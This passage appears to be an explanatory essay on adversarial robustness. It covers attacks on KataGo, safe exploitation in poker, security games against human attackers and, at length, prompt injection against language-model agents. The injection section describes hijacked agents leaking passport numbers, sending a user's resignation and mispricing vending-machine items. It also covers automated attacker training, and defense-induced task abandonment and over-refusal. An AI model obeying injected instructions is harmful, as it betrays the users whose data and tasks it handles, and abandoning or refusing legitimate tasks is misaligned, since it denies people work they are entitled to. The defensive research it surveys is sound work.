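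Tseng and colleagues define a second measure, *training-compute robustness*, as the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the policy a given share of the time. Here too, a successful attack gives only an upper bound, because a better training method might need less compute. For win rates up to half, the measure can't exceed the compute used to train the policy, because anyone who repeats that training gets an equal opponent, which wins half its games. An attacker who steals the network's weights gets an equal opponent without any training.

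The nine rounds show that a failed attack can make a policy look more robust than it is. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained against, and an evaluator who stopped there might have called those versions robust. The ninth adversary later beat all those versions, even when they searched deeply. The researchers think the earlier adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

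Small choices in training can decide whether an attack succeeds. In round four, the adversary won only 3% of its games when it began training against KataGo at 64 visits, and it showed no sign of improving. It made progress when it began at 4 visits instead. The starting network also matters. The gift attack came from an adversary whose starting network had not yet learned to build rings, while adversaries that started from later stages kept finding new rings. A serious test therefore needs several adversaries with different starting points, and its results need to include how much search the defender used and how much compute each attacker had. The first outsider's results, for example, would support opposite conclusions at 512 and 4,096 visits.

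It is also hard to tell when an attacker has had enough training. The first outsider trained for 1,401 GPU-days, and by the end its progress had stalled at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits. But the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found the strategy that beat KataGo at high search.

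## Is worst-case play still best when something is known about the opponent?

The adversaries that beat KataGo won by finding its mistakes. A player can also look for an opponent's mistakes, which a worst-case policy isn't designed to do. But changing a policy to exploit one opponent makes it exploitable by others, so the player has to decide how much risk the extra winnings justify.

A *best response* to an opponent's strategy is the strategy that earns the most against it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, like the saddle point in the example of the guard with two sites. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium strategy is also a worst-case policy, since it earns at least the value of the game, $v$, against anyone. If $u(\sigma,\tau)$ is what strategy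 $\sigma$ earns on average against strategy $\tau$, then

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = v - \min_\tau u(\sigma,\tau)$$

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, but it may earn little from a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. It does better in poker, where some moves lose money against any good strategy. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, note that even experienced players often make such moves. Equilibrium play still misses most of the available winnings.

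### Restricted Nash responses

Suppose an opponent has played rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the best response is to play paper every time, which averages 0.25 a round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

In 2007 Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a compromise called the *restricted Nash response*. It assumes that the opponent follows a model $\hat\tau$ with probability $p$ and otherwise plays the best reply to the player's strategy:

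$$\max_\sigma \Big\{\, p\,u(\sigma,\hat\tau) + (1-p)\min_\tau u(\sigma,\tau) \Big\}$$

Setting $p = 0$ gives the worst-case policy, and $p = 1$ gives the best response to the model. For the opponent who favors rock, the solutions are:

| $p$ | Rock, paper, scissors | Earnings against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 to 0.89 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
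| Above 0.89 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy earns two-thirds of the possible gain with a third of the best response's exploitability. It replaces scissors, the worst move against this opponent, with more paper, and keeps rock in case the opponent switches to scissors. Tossing a coin to choose between the equilibrium strategy and the best response is worse on both counts, earning 0.125 with an exploitability of 0.5.

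Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found a much better trade-off in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. One of their opponents called bets too often. Given an exact model of this opponent, a restricted response with $p = 0.5$ won 46% of what the full best response won, at 6% of its exploitability. (Their version applies $p$ separately at each decision.)

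The trade-off varied a lot between opponents. Against one that was close to equilibrium, responses with low exploitability won almost nothing. The full best response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable strategy in this comparison, at 3.01 chips a hand, because a best response goes to extremes even when the mistakes it exploits are tiny.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

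*Safe exploitation*, which Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied in 2015, has the stricter aim of exploiting the opponent without ever doing worse overall, in expectation, than equilibrium play. The player tracks how much the opponent has given away through mistakes and risks no more than that.

Kuhn poker, which has only a jack, a queen and a king, shows how the account works. Each player puts in one chip, gets one card, and can then bet one more chip. Calling a bet with the jack always loses 2 chips, while folding loses 1, so an opponent who calls with it gives away one chip. The player sees the jack when both sides show their cards, and can then play, for example, 20 hands with a strategy whose exploitability is 0.05 chips per hand. Even if the opponent made the mistake as bait, the expected loss over those hands is at most the one chip already given away.

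The running total of what the opponent has given away can include only mistakes the player can recognize. An opponent who folds the king to a bet gives away 3 chips, by losing 1 instead of winning 2, but the player never sees the folded card and so can't count the mistake. Chips won by luck don't count either. In rock-paper-scissors, every move breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy, so the opponent never gives anything away and a strictly safe player can never start exploiting them.

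### Setting a limit on exploitability

Li and Huang allow a fixed risk on every hand, whether or not the opponent has given anything away. Their method, CS-RNR, starts with an equilibrium strategy and adjusts it at set points during play:

1. It counts the opponent's actions in 12 kinds of situation, such as facing a raise with a pair.
2. It looks for actions whose frequency clearly differs from equilibrium play, by more than 10 percentage points even after allowing for chance.
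3. It builds a cautious model of the opponent, using the smallest deviations consistent with the data.
4. It computes restricted responses to this model at different values of $p$.
5. It calculates the exact exploitability of each response it considers and rejects any above 0.15 chips a hand.

The last step doesn't use the model, so a wrong model can waste an opportunity but can't raise the expected loss above the limit.

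Li and Huang compared six methods against 24 flawed opponents, with ten runs of 800 hands for each. Half the opponents made one or two glaring blunders, and half deviated slightly throughout. The *binary gate* plays equilibrium while occasionally testing a possible weakness, and switches to a full best response once it has won enough from these tests. The fixed mixture plays a best response to the model with probability 0.5 and equilibrium otherwise, and the fixed restricted response uses $p = 0.5$. Gains are measured relative to equilibrium play, in chips per hand over the last fifth of the hands.

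| Method | Gain | Opponents exploited | Opponents it lost to | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 24 | 0 | 6.11 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | 11 | 3 | Not certified |
| Fixed mixture | 0.227 | 13 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Fixed restricted response | 0.193 | 13 | 0 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 | 0 | 0.150 |

The fixed mixture gained slightly more than CS-RNR but was nearly 14 times as exploitable. The fixed restricted response did almost as well as CS-RNR and stayed below the limit, though the method does not guarantee this. In a smaller test with $p = 0.7$, its exploitability rose to 0.248.

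Suppose some opponents are flawed like these 24 and the rest know the player's strategy and respond perfectly. By the break-even formula, equilibrium play has a better average than CS-RNR only if perfect opponents make up more than about 58% of the total. The threshold for the fixed mixture is 10%. These rough figures compare an average gain with the highest exploitability in any run, so they favor equilibrium play.

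### Opponents who set traps

Li and Huang also tested CS-RNR against opponents that adapted. One computed a new best response every time CS-RNR changed its strategy. CS-RNR never lost more than 0.063 chips a hand to it in expectation, while the same system without a limit lost 1.79. Another opponent made obvious mistakes until CS-RNR began to exploit them, then switched to a best response. CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand to this trick, compared with 1.25 without the limit.

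In return for this safety, CS-RNR wins only 18% of what a best response to the true opponent would win, and it learns slowly. Recognizing that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 observations of each kind of situation. In a separate test on the 12 opponents with slight deviations, CS-RNR started exploiting only one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000.

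The method also has to compute an exact best response to its own strategy, which is possible in Leduc but not in full-size poker.

### Stratego without a model of the opponent

In larger games, the strongest evidence for playing without a model of the opponent comes from Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the other's flag, learning what an opposing piece is only when it fights. Bluffing matters, but a bluff is worth less the more the opponent expects it, according to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026). A good player therefore has to randomize.

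*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in September 2026) describes Ataraxos, a program trained entirely by self-play for less than $8,000. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and the researchers paid him $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee.

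Self-play training can cycle, like the alternating training of robots. To prevent this, Ataraxos's training penalizes the program for moving too far from random play, and makes smaller updates as the penalty shrinks. For the network that chooses moves, the penalty's weight falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 during training. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too quickly, the program became predictable and often easy to exploit.

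The penalty pulls the policy away from equilibrium, and reducing the penalty lets the policy get closer. But the training has no target for how close, and the researchers don't report the final program's exploitability. Calculating it exactly would require finding a best response in a game with more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of the pieces. An earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, was explicitly designed to learn an approximate Nash equilibrium, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

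A test of Ataraxos shows the danger of relying on an assumed opponent. Before each move, the program simulates how the game might continue if both sides play like its own network. It then shifts toward the moves that did best, with a penalty for departing from the network's original choice. This search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, much lower than with no search, because the program had adapted too closely to the network's style of play, which other opponents didn't share.

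Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) also used self-play to train an agent for Generals.io, a strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, they report that it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

These results show that a policy can beat experts without a model of how they play, even when the experts have many games to adapt. They don't show that the policies are close to unexploitable, since KataGo was also far stronger than any human and a newly trained adversary still beat it. A champion with 20 games can't search for weaknesses as thoroughly as a program that trains on millions.

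### Guarding sites against people

Equilibrium plans did less well in experiments where people chose which site to attack. In these *security games*, the defender commits to a probability of guarding each site, and the attacker sees those probabilities before choosing. The two sides may value the sites differently, so the game isn't necessarily zero-sum.

An example with two airport terminals and one guard shows why this matters:

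| | Attacker, if unguarded | Attacker, if guarded | Defender, if unguarded | Defender, if guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal A | 6 | −4 | −3 | 2 |
| Terminal B | 4 | −6 | −10 | 2 |

If the guard is at A with probability $x$, an attack on A earns the attacker $6 - 10x$ on average and an attack on B earns $10x - 6$. The standard equilibrium plan sets $x = 0.6$, which makes both averages zero. The plan relies on the attacker breaking the tie in the defender's favor by attacking A, which gives the defender a score of 0. An attacker who chooses B instead earns the same average, but the defender's score falls to −5.2.

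In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistake can't hurt a defender who plays the equilibrium strategy. In a security game that isn't zero-sum, a mistake that barely lowers the attacker's payoff can greatly lower the defender's. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) describes three ways to deal with this.

*COBRA* assumes that the attacker may choose any site whose expected value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and plans for the worst of those choices. It also allows for *anchoring*, the tendency to stick to an initial guess about where the guards are. Earlier experiments had found that allowing for anchoring helped when attackers could observe only a limited number of patrols. But COBRA does not protect against a mistake that lowers the attacker's expected value by more than $\varepsilon$.

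*BRQR* replaces that cutoff with a behavioral model called *quantal response*. If an attack on site $t$ is worth $U_t$ to the attacker, the probability of choosing it is

$$q_t = \frac{e^{\lambda U_t}}{\sum_s e^{\lambda U_s}}$$

An attacker with a high $\lambda$ nearly always picks the best site, and one with $\lambda = 0$ picks at random. The defender chooses the plan with the best average score against this attacker, so BRQR is an expected-value policy.

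*MATCH* returns to robust optimization. It requires that if the attacker departs from its best choice, the defender loses at most $\beta$ times as much as the attacker does. With $\beta = 1$, an attacker who gives up 2 points can lower the defender's score by at most 2.

The table shows the results of these plans for the two terminals. The last column gives the average score against a quantal-response attacker with $\lambda = 0.76$, a value researchers estimated from people's choices.

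| Plan | Guard at A | Score if A is attacked | Score if B is attacked | Average against the error-prone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equilibrium | 60% | 0 | −5.2 | −2.60 |
| COBRA, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 55% | −0.25 | −4.6 | −1.64 |
| BRQR, $\lambda = 0.76$ | 45% | −0.75 | −3.4 | −1.00 |
| MATCH, $\beta = 1$ | 46% | −0.70 | −3.5 | −1.00 |
| Maximin | 29% | −1.53 | −1.53 | −1.53 |

BRQR has to do best in the last column because it is optimized for exactly this attacker. MATCH does almost as well without using $\lambda$. Maximin does better than the standard plan but is too cautious here, since it gives up 0.75 or more at A to protect against an attack on B that few attackers would choose.

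### Which plans did best against people

The experiments used an online game, "The guards and treasures", modeled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. The defender has three guards for eight sites. Players see the chance that each site is guarded and both sides' rewards and penalties, then choose one site to attack.

Pita and colleagues recruited 253 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The players completed 5,956 games in total, and each received $1.50 plus a bonus based on their points. The study tested six kinds of plan, including all five in the table above, and varied how much the players could observe. Two extra games had an obviously best site, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who did not choose it.

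BRQR, which is built on a model of people's mistakes, had already beaten the leading earlier methods, including COBRA. MATCH, a robust method that doesn't try to predict those mistakes, then beat BRQR in a comparison covering more than 100 *payoff structures*, or sets of rewards and penalties. MATCH won even when the researchers re-estimated $\lambda$ from plenty of data and left $\beta$ at 1.

The model turned out to be the problem. In 2013 Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, found that quantal response fitted people's choices in only 8% of 100 payoff structures. They replaced the expected value $U_t$ with a simple weighted sum:

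$$\hat U_t = -9.85\,x_t + 0.37\,R_t + 0.15\,P_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the probability that site $t$ is guarded, $R_t$ is the attacker's reward and $P_t$ is the attacker's penalty, which is negative. Raising the chance of a guard by 10 percentage points deters attackers as much as lowering the reward by 2.7 points. The new model fitted 51% of the payoff structures, although its weights came from only 33 people playing ten games.

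*SU-BRQR* plans against this model. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with MATCH on 22 payoff structures. Payoffs ranged from −10 to 10, and at least 45 people played each game. The full study, which also included experts and a larger game, had 547 participants and 11,102 games. They also made improved versions of MATCH that used the new measure of what attackers want, chose $\beta$ with the behavioral model, or did both. The table counts the payoff structures where one plan gave the defender a significantly better average score.

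| SU-BRQR compared with | SU-BRQR better | No clear difference | SU-BRQR worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| MATCH with the new measure | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| MATCH with a tuned $\beta$ | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| MATCH with both | 5 | 14 | 3 |

A plan based on a good behavioral model beat a robust plan that didn't use one, but most of that advantage disappeared once the robust plan used the same model. The researchers also picked payoff structures on which the plans differed, so the difference may be smaller in a typical case.

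Online workers may not behave like real attackers, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested current and former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. These experts chose more rationally than the online workers. SU-BRQR, with its weights unchanged, still did significantly better than the standard equilibrium plan and beat MATCH by a smaller margin. A model fitted to one group can therefore carry over to a more skilled one.

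### If attackers learn about the model

None of these attackers had a reason to mislead the defender. They saw a fixed plan, chose a site and collected their points. They already knew how likely each site was to have a guard, so learning that the defender had modeled them would not have revealed anything more about the guards.

It might have made them think harder, but that alone would do limited damage. In the terminal example, the BRQR plan scores −0.75 against a perfectly rational attacker, who hits A. The standard plan would score close to 0 if it guarded A slightly less than 60% of the time to break the tie. The experts' choices also suggest that a behavioral model can still be useful against people who make fewer mistakes.

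The danger is greater if the defender keeps updating the model. Suppose attackers always choose A for a few months. The defender's estimate of $\lambda$ rises, because they seem never to make mistakes, and the plan moves back toward guarding A 60% of the time. The attackers can then switch to B with almost no loss to themselves, and the defender scores about −5.2 instead of the −3.4 under the original BRQR plan. The experiments didn't test this kind of deception.

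Attackers can't use this trick against MATCH with a fixed $\beta$, because it doesn't learn from their choices. Using the fitted measure of what attackers want weakens that protection, since the limit on the defender's loss then depends on that measure being right.

A defender who wants to keep learning could instead set a limit on the worst score, as Li and Huang did in poker. In a security game, this limit is easy to check because the worst score is the lowest one at any site. Suppose the defender of the two terminals accepts a worst score up to 1 point below maximin's −1.53. The best plan then guards A about 38% of the time and averages −1.16 against the error-prone attacker. This plan achieves about 70% of BRQR's improvement over maximin, with just over half the added risk, and an attacker who misleads the defender cannot push the expected score below −2.53.

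## Can language-model agents be hardened against attackers who adapt?

The attackers in the airport experiments had eight sites to choose from, but someone attacking a *language-model agent* can write anything. Such an agent is a program that uses a language model, a neural network that produces text, to act on a user's behalf. It calls *tools* to open web pages, search an inbox or make a payment. The model receives the results as text alongside the user's request, and models don't reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from data they should only read.

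In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, to make it do something the user didn't ask for. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of unread emails, one of which tells the agent to forward tax documents to the attacker. This is an *indirect* injection, because the instructions arrive through outside content. In a *direct* injection, the user types them.

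### Why the worst case is hard to define

A prompt injection is a false observation, like those that made the walking robots fall over. The robots' attacker could shift each reading by at most a fixed amount, but injected text has no such limit, so nobody can write down the uncertainty set. A robot can also protect itself by reacting less to what it observes, but an agent has to use an email's contents to summarize it.

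Let $u = 1$ if the agent finishes the user's task and $a = 1$ if it carries out the attacker's, with both zero otherwise. A worst-case policy would solve

$$\max_\theta \; \min_x \; \mathbb{E}\big[u\,(1-a)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $x$ for the injected text. The average is over users' requests and private data, which the attacker usually doesn't know in advance. Refusing every task would make $a$ zero, but it would also make $u$ zero.

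The minimum over $x$ matters because attackers can adapt by running the agent, seeing what it does and revising the text. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker also knows which defense is in place. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so filtering out suspicious phrases is unlikely to be enough.

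### The training loop

Developers can't check every possible text, so they train a second model to find harmful ones:

1. The agent stays fixed while the attacker model writes several injections for a task. A simulator runs the agent on each.
2. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker model more likely to write injections like the ones that worked.
3. The successful injections become training data.
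4. The agent trains on tasks that contain them, mixed with clean tasks. It either imitates correct responses or attempts the tasks itself, with a reward of $u(1-a)$.
5. Developers test the retrained agent, and may start again with a new attacker.

In a common version of step 2, the algorithm compares each injection with the others in its group. If $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the advantage is

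$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If one of six attempts succeeds, the successful text gets an advantage of about 2.2 and the others about −0.4. If all six fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker model learns nothing. This makes it difficult to train a new attacker against an agent that already resists nearly every attack. An attacker that makes no progress may simply have had no first success to learn from.

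### Fixed and adaptive attacks on Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, adversarially trained Google's Gemini language models. In their tests, a conversation contains private information, such as a passport number, and the agent then reads an email or calendar entry containing an injection. The attack succeeds only if the agent sends the information out through a working tool call.

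The researchers first attacked an undefended Gemini 2.0. In every setting, at least one of three automated attacks succeeded in more than 70% of the test conversations, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop.

For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind generated thousands of successful injections across many tools and conversations. It paired them with responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, trained the model to imitate those responses, and added reinforcement learning. It then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5.

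The result was much less encouraging when the attacks could adapt to Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often three of these attacks obtained a passport number. TAP and Actor-Critic use ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for meaningless strings that work.

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
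| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Adversarial training cut the attacks' average success rate from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the best method, and on the calendar task the best method still worked almost every time. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so protection against the strongest attack may not carry over well to new tools.

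The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues think the greater capability probably made the attacks in ordinary language harder to stop, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better.

On the calendar task, a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information helped more than the training did. It cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%. With the same warning, TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. However, users sometimes want an agent to share private details with someone they trust, and the warning could prevent that.

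Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss on other tasks. Their main evidence is Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1,392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers. That score made it competitive with other top models, but a modest loss would be easy to miss without comparing it to the same model trained without attacks.

### OpenAI's automated attackers

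In December 2025, OpenAI described a similar loop for the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker model can test an injection in a simulator and revise it several times before finalizing it. It sees the agent's full reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. It found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

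OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The announcement gives no success rates from before or after the training, so it doesn't show how much the loop helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker model trained by self-play against a varied group of defender models. The attacker earns a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Training the attacker used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

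In a test on scenarios new to it, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulated copy, it made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

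OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on the new GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all of GPT-Red's direct injections, 0.05% succeeded against the new model. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injection, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

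The 0.05% figure comes from scenarios held out of training, and GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing how the model responded. But GPT-Red finished its own training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so it never trained against the hardened model. The figure may therefore understate the worst case, as KataGo's results against an old attacker did.

OpenAI says the model's normal capabilities were unaffected and that the company also tested for needless refusals. The announcement gives no scores for either, so readers can't calculate how much ordinary performance, if any, the model lost in becoming more robust.

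### One attempt or two hundred

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 200 attempts and 39% after 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

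A *system card* is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. According to VentureBeat, in one setting in a February 2026 card from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79% without safeguards, so the failures were probably concentrated in certain scenarios, while others held up even after 200 attempts.

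Later models did better on some tests. According to a summary by the agency Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the success rate per attempt, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. Attackers failed in nearly every scenario if it is instead the rate per scenario.

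Anthropic's own card reports that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But across all the tests of malicious attacks on agents, it performed about as well as earlier models.

An agent's robustness also depends on how the attack reaches it. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection, which an agent can encounter when it reads other people's web pages and emails. The failure rate was thus nearly 300 times as high for indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for GPT-5.6.

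### More attacks, or more kinds of attack

The loop can produce thousands of injections that all exploit the same weakness, because once the attacker model finds an injection that works, it can keep earning rewards by rewording it. Researchers call this *mode collapse*. Some methods reward the attacker model for varying its text, but it can earn that reward by changing the words and keeping the same idea.

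He and colleagues tested whether this makes the training data less useful. They ran two existing attacker-training methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks and trained agents on the successful attacks. They then tested the agents on 40 cases from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, against one fixed attack and two automated searches that made at most about 250 attempts per case. The table shows the highest success rate among the three attacks for two small open models and two ways of training the agent. It also includes the researchers' own attacker method, part of a system called PIPETTE.

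| Model | Source of attacks | Successful attacks collected | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| | PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| | PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith supplied two-thirds more successful attacks than RL-Hammer for training the first two Qwen agents by reinforcement learning, yet attackers hijacked the agent trained with PISmith in 19 of the 40 cases and the one trained with RL-Hammer in 11. That eight-case gap could be partly luck. PISmith's larger collection also gave worse results in both Llama comparisons, but slightly better results when the Qwen agent learned by imitation.

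PIPETTE's attacker gets a bonus for new kinds of attack. One language model describes how each successful attack works, and an algorithm reduces the descriptions to 32 basic strategies. Another model then rates how fully the known strategies explain each new attack, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. If that rating is $E$, the bonus is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} 1 - E & \text{if the attack succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

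A successful attack that the known strategies explain almost completely, with $E = 0.9$, earns a bonus of 0.1, while one with $E = 0.2$ earns 0.8. The attack has to work to earn the bonus, so nonsense earns nothing. The algorithm updates the list of strategies every 25 training steps, so the attacker model can't keep earning the bonus for the same discovery.

PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest hijack rate in all four comparisons, but they were also the most numerous, so the experiment doesn't show whether their variety or their number made the difference. He and colleagues found that the strategies in PIPETTE's collection explained more of an unseen set of attacks than those in the other two collections, but a language model made that judgment, and nobody has checked its ratings against human ones. Variety is a plausible explanation and fits KataGo's trouble with new kinds of ring.

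### Unfinished tasks

Adversarial training can also teach an agent to abandon tasks it could otherwise complete. Before training, Llama-8B completed 39 of 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. It completed 15 after imitation learning on RL-Hammer's attacks and 29 after reinforcement learning on the same attacks. Qwen3-4B lost less, going from 60 tasks to 48 with imitation learning and 53 with reinforcement learning.

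One possible reason is that the reward $u(1-a)$ treats two different failures alike. An agent that ignores the injection but stops halfway through the user's task gets zero, the same as an agent that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE therefore also rewards individual words, or pieces of words, called *tokens*. During training, the developers know where the injection is, so they can measure how likely the agent would be to write each token $y$ if told to ignore the injection and if told to follow it:

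$$r(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid \text{told to ignore it})}{\pi(y \mid \text{told to follow it})}$$

A token with a probability of 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so training makes it more likely. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check the text it has read for instructions and to confirm that each planned action serves the user's request.

With these additions, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 clean tasks (64.95%), compared with 60 (61.86%) before any adversarial training. Three tasks is too small a difference to show an improvement, but the results show no sign of the losses that plain adversarial training caused.

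The next table compares PIPETTE with other trained defenses on three models. The hijack rates come from the two automated searches on the 40 cases, and the last column covers the 97 clean tasks. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had already received some training on which instructions to trust.

| Model | Defense | Hijacked by TAP | Hijacked by Genetic | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
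| Llama-8B | None added | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None added | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

PIPETTE did best under both searches and changed the number of completed clean tasks by only one on each model. However, when Qwen3.6-27B was under attack, the PIPETTE agent completed the user's task in 87.5% to 90% of cases, compared with 97.5% for the undefended agent, which often obeyed the attacker as well.

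These hijack rates are rough. The 10% on GPT-OSS-20B is 4 cases out of 40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 24%. The researchers picked the 40 cases because simpler attacks had already worked on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so attacks on typical tasks would probably succeed less often. But a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks in both searches, and a stronger attacker, or one with a larger budget, might succeed more often.

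The searches adapted to each finished agent, one case at a time, but He and colleagues ran the training loop only once and did not train a new attacker model against the hardened agents. They acknowledge that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after hardening.

Defenses that leave the model unchanged can also prevent the agent from completing tasks. Some use a separate detector that discards any document it flags, including the parts the user needs, so an attacker who can't take over the agent can still keep it from doing its job. With one such detector, PromptGuard, Qwen3-4B completed 64% of clean tasks but only 26% of tasks under fixed attacks. Under the same attacks, it completed 44% with no defense, and the PIPETTE agent completed 58%.

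For the leading commercial models, most published evidence concerns refusals of users' requests. According to OpenAI's safety overview, GPT-6 Astra refuses requests unnecessarily less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles harmful requests more safely. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more legitimate requests in a set of cybersecurity-related coding tests. Anthropic also reports that its later model Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. These models differ in many ways besides their training against injections, so the changes in refusals may have other causes.

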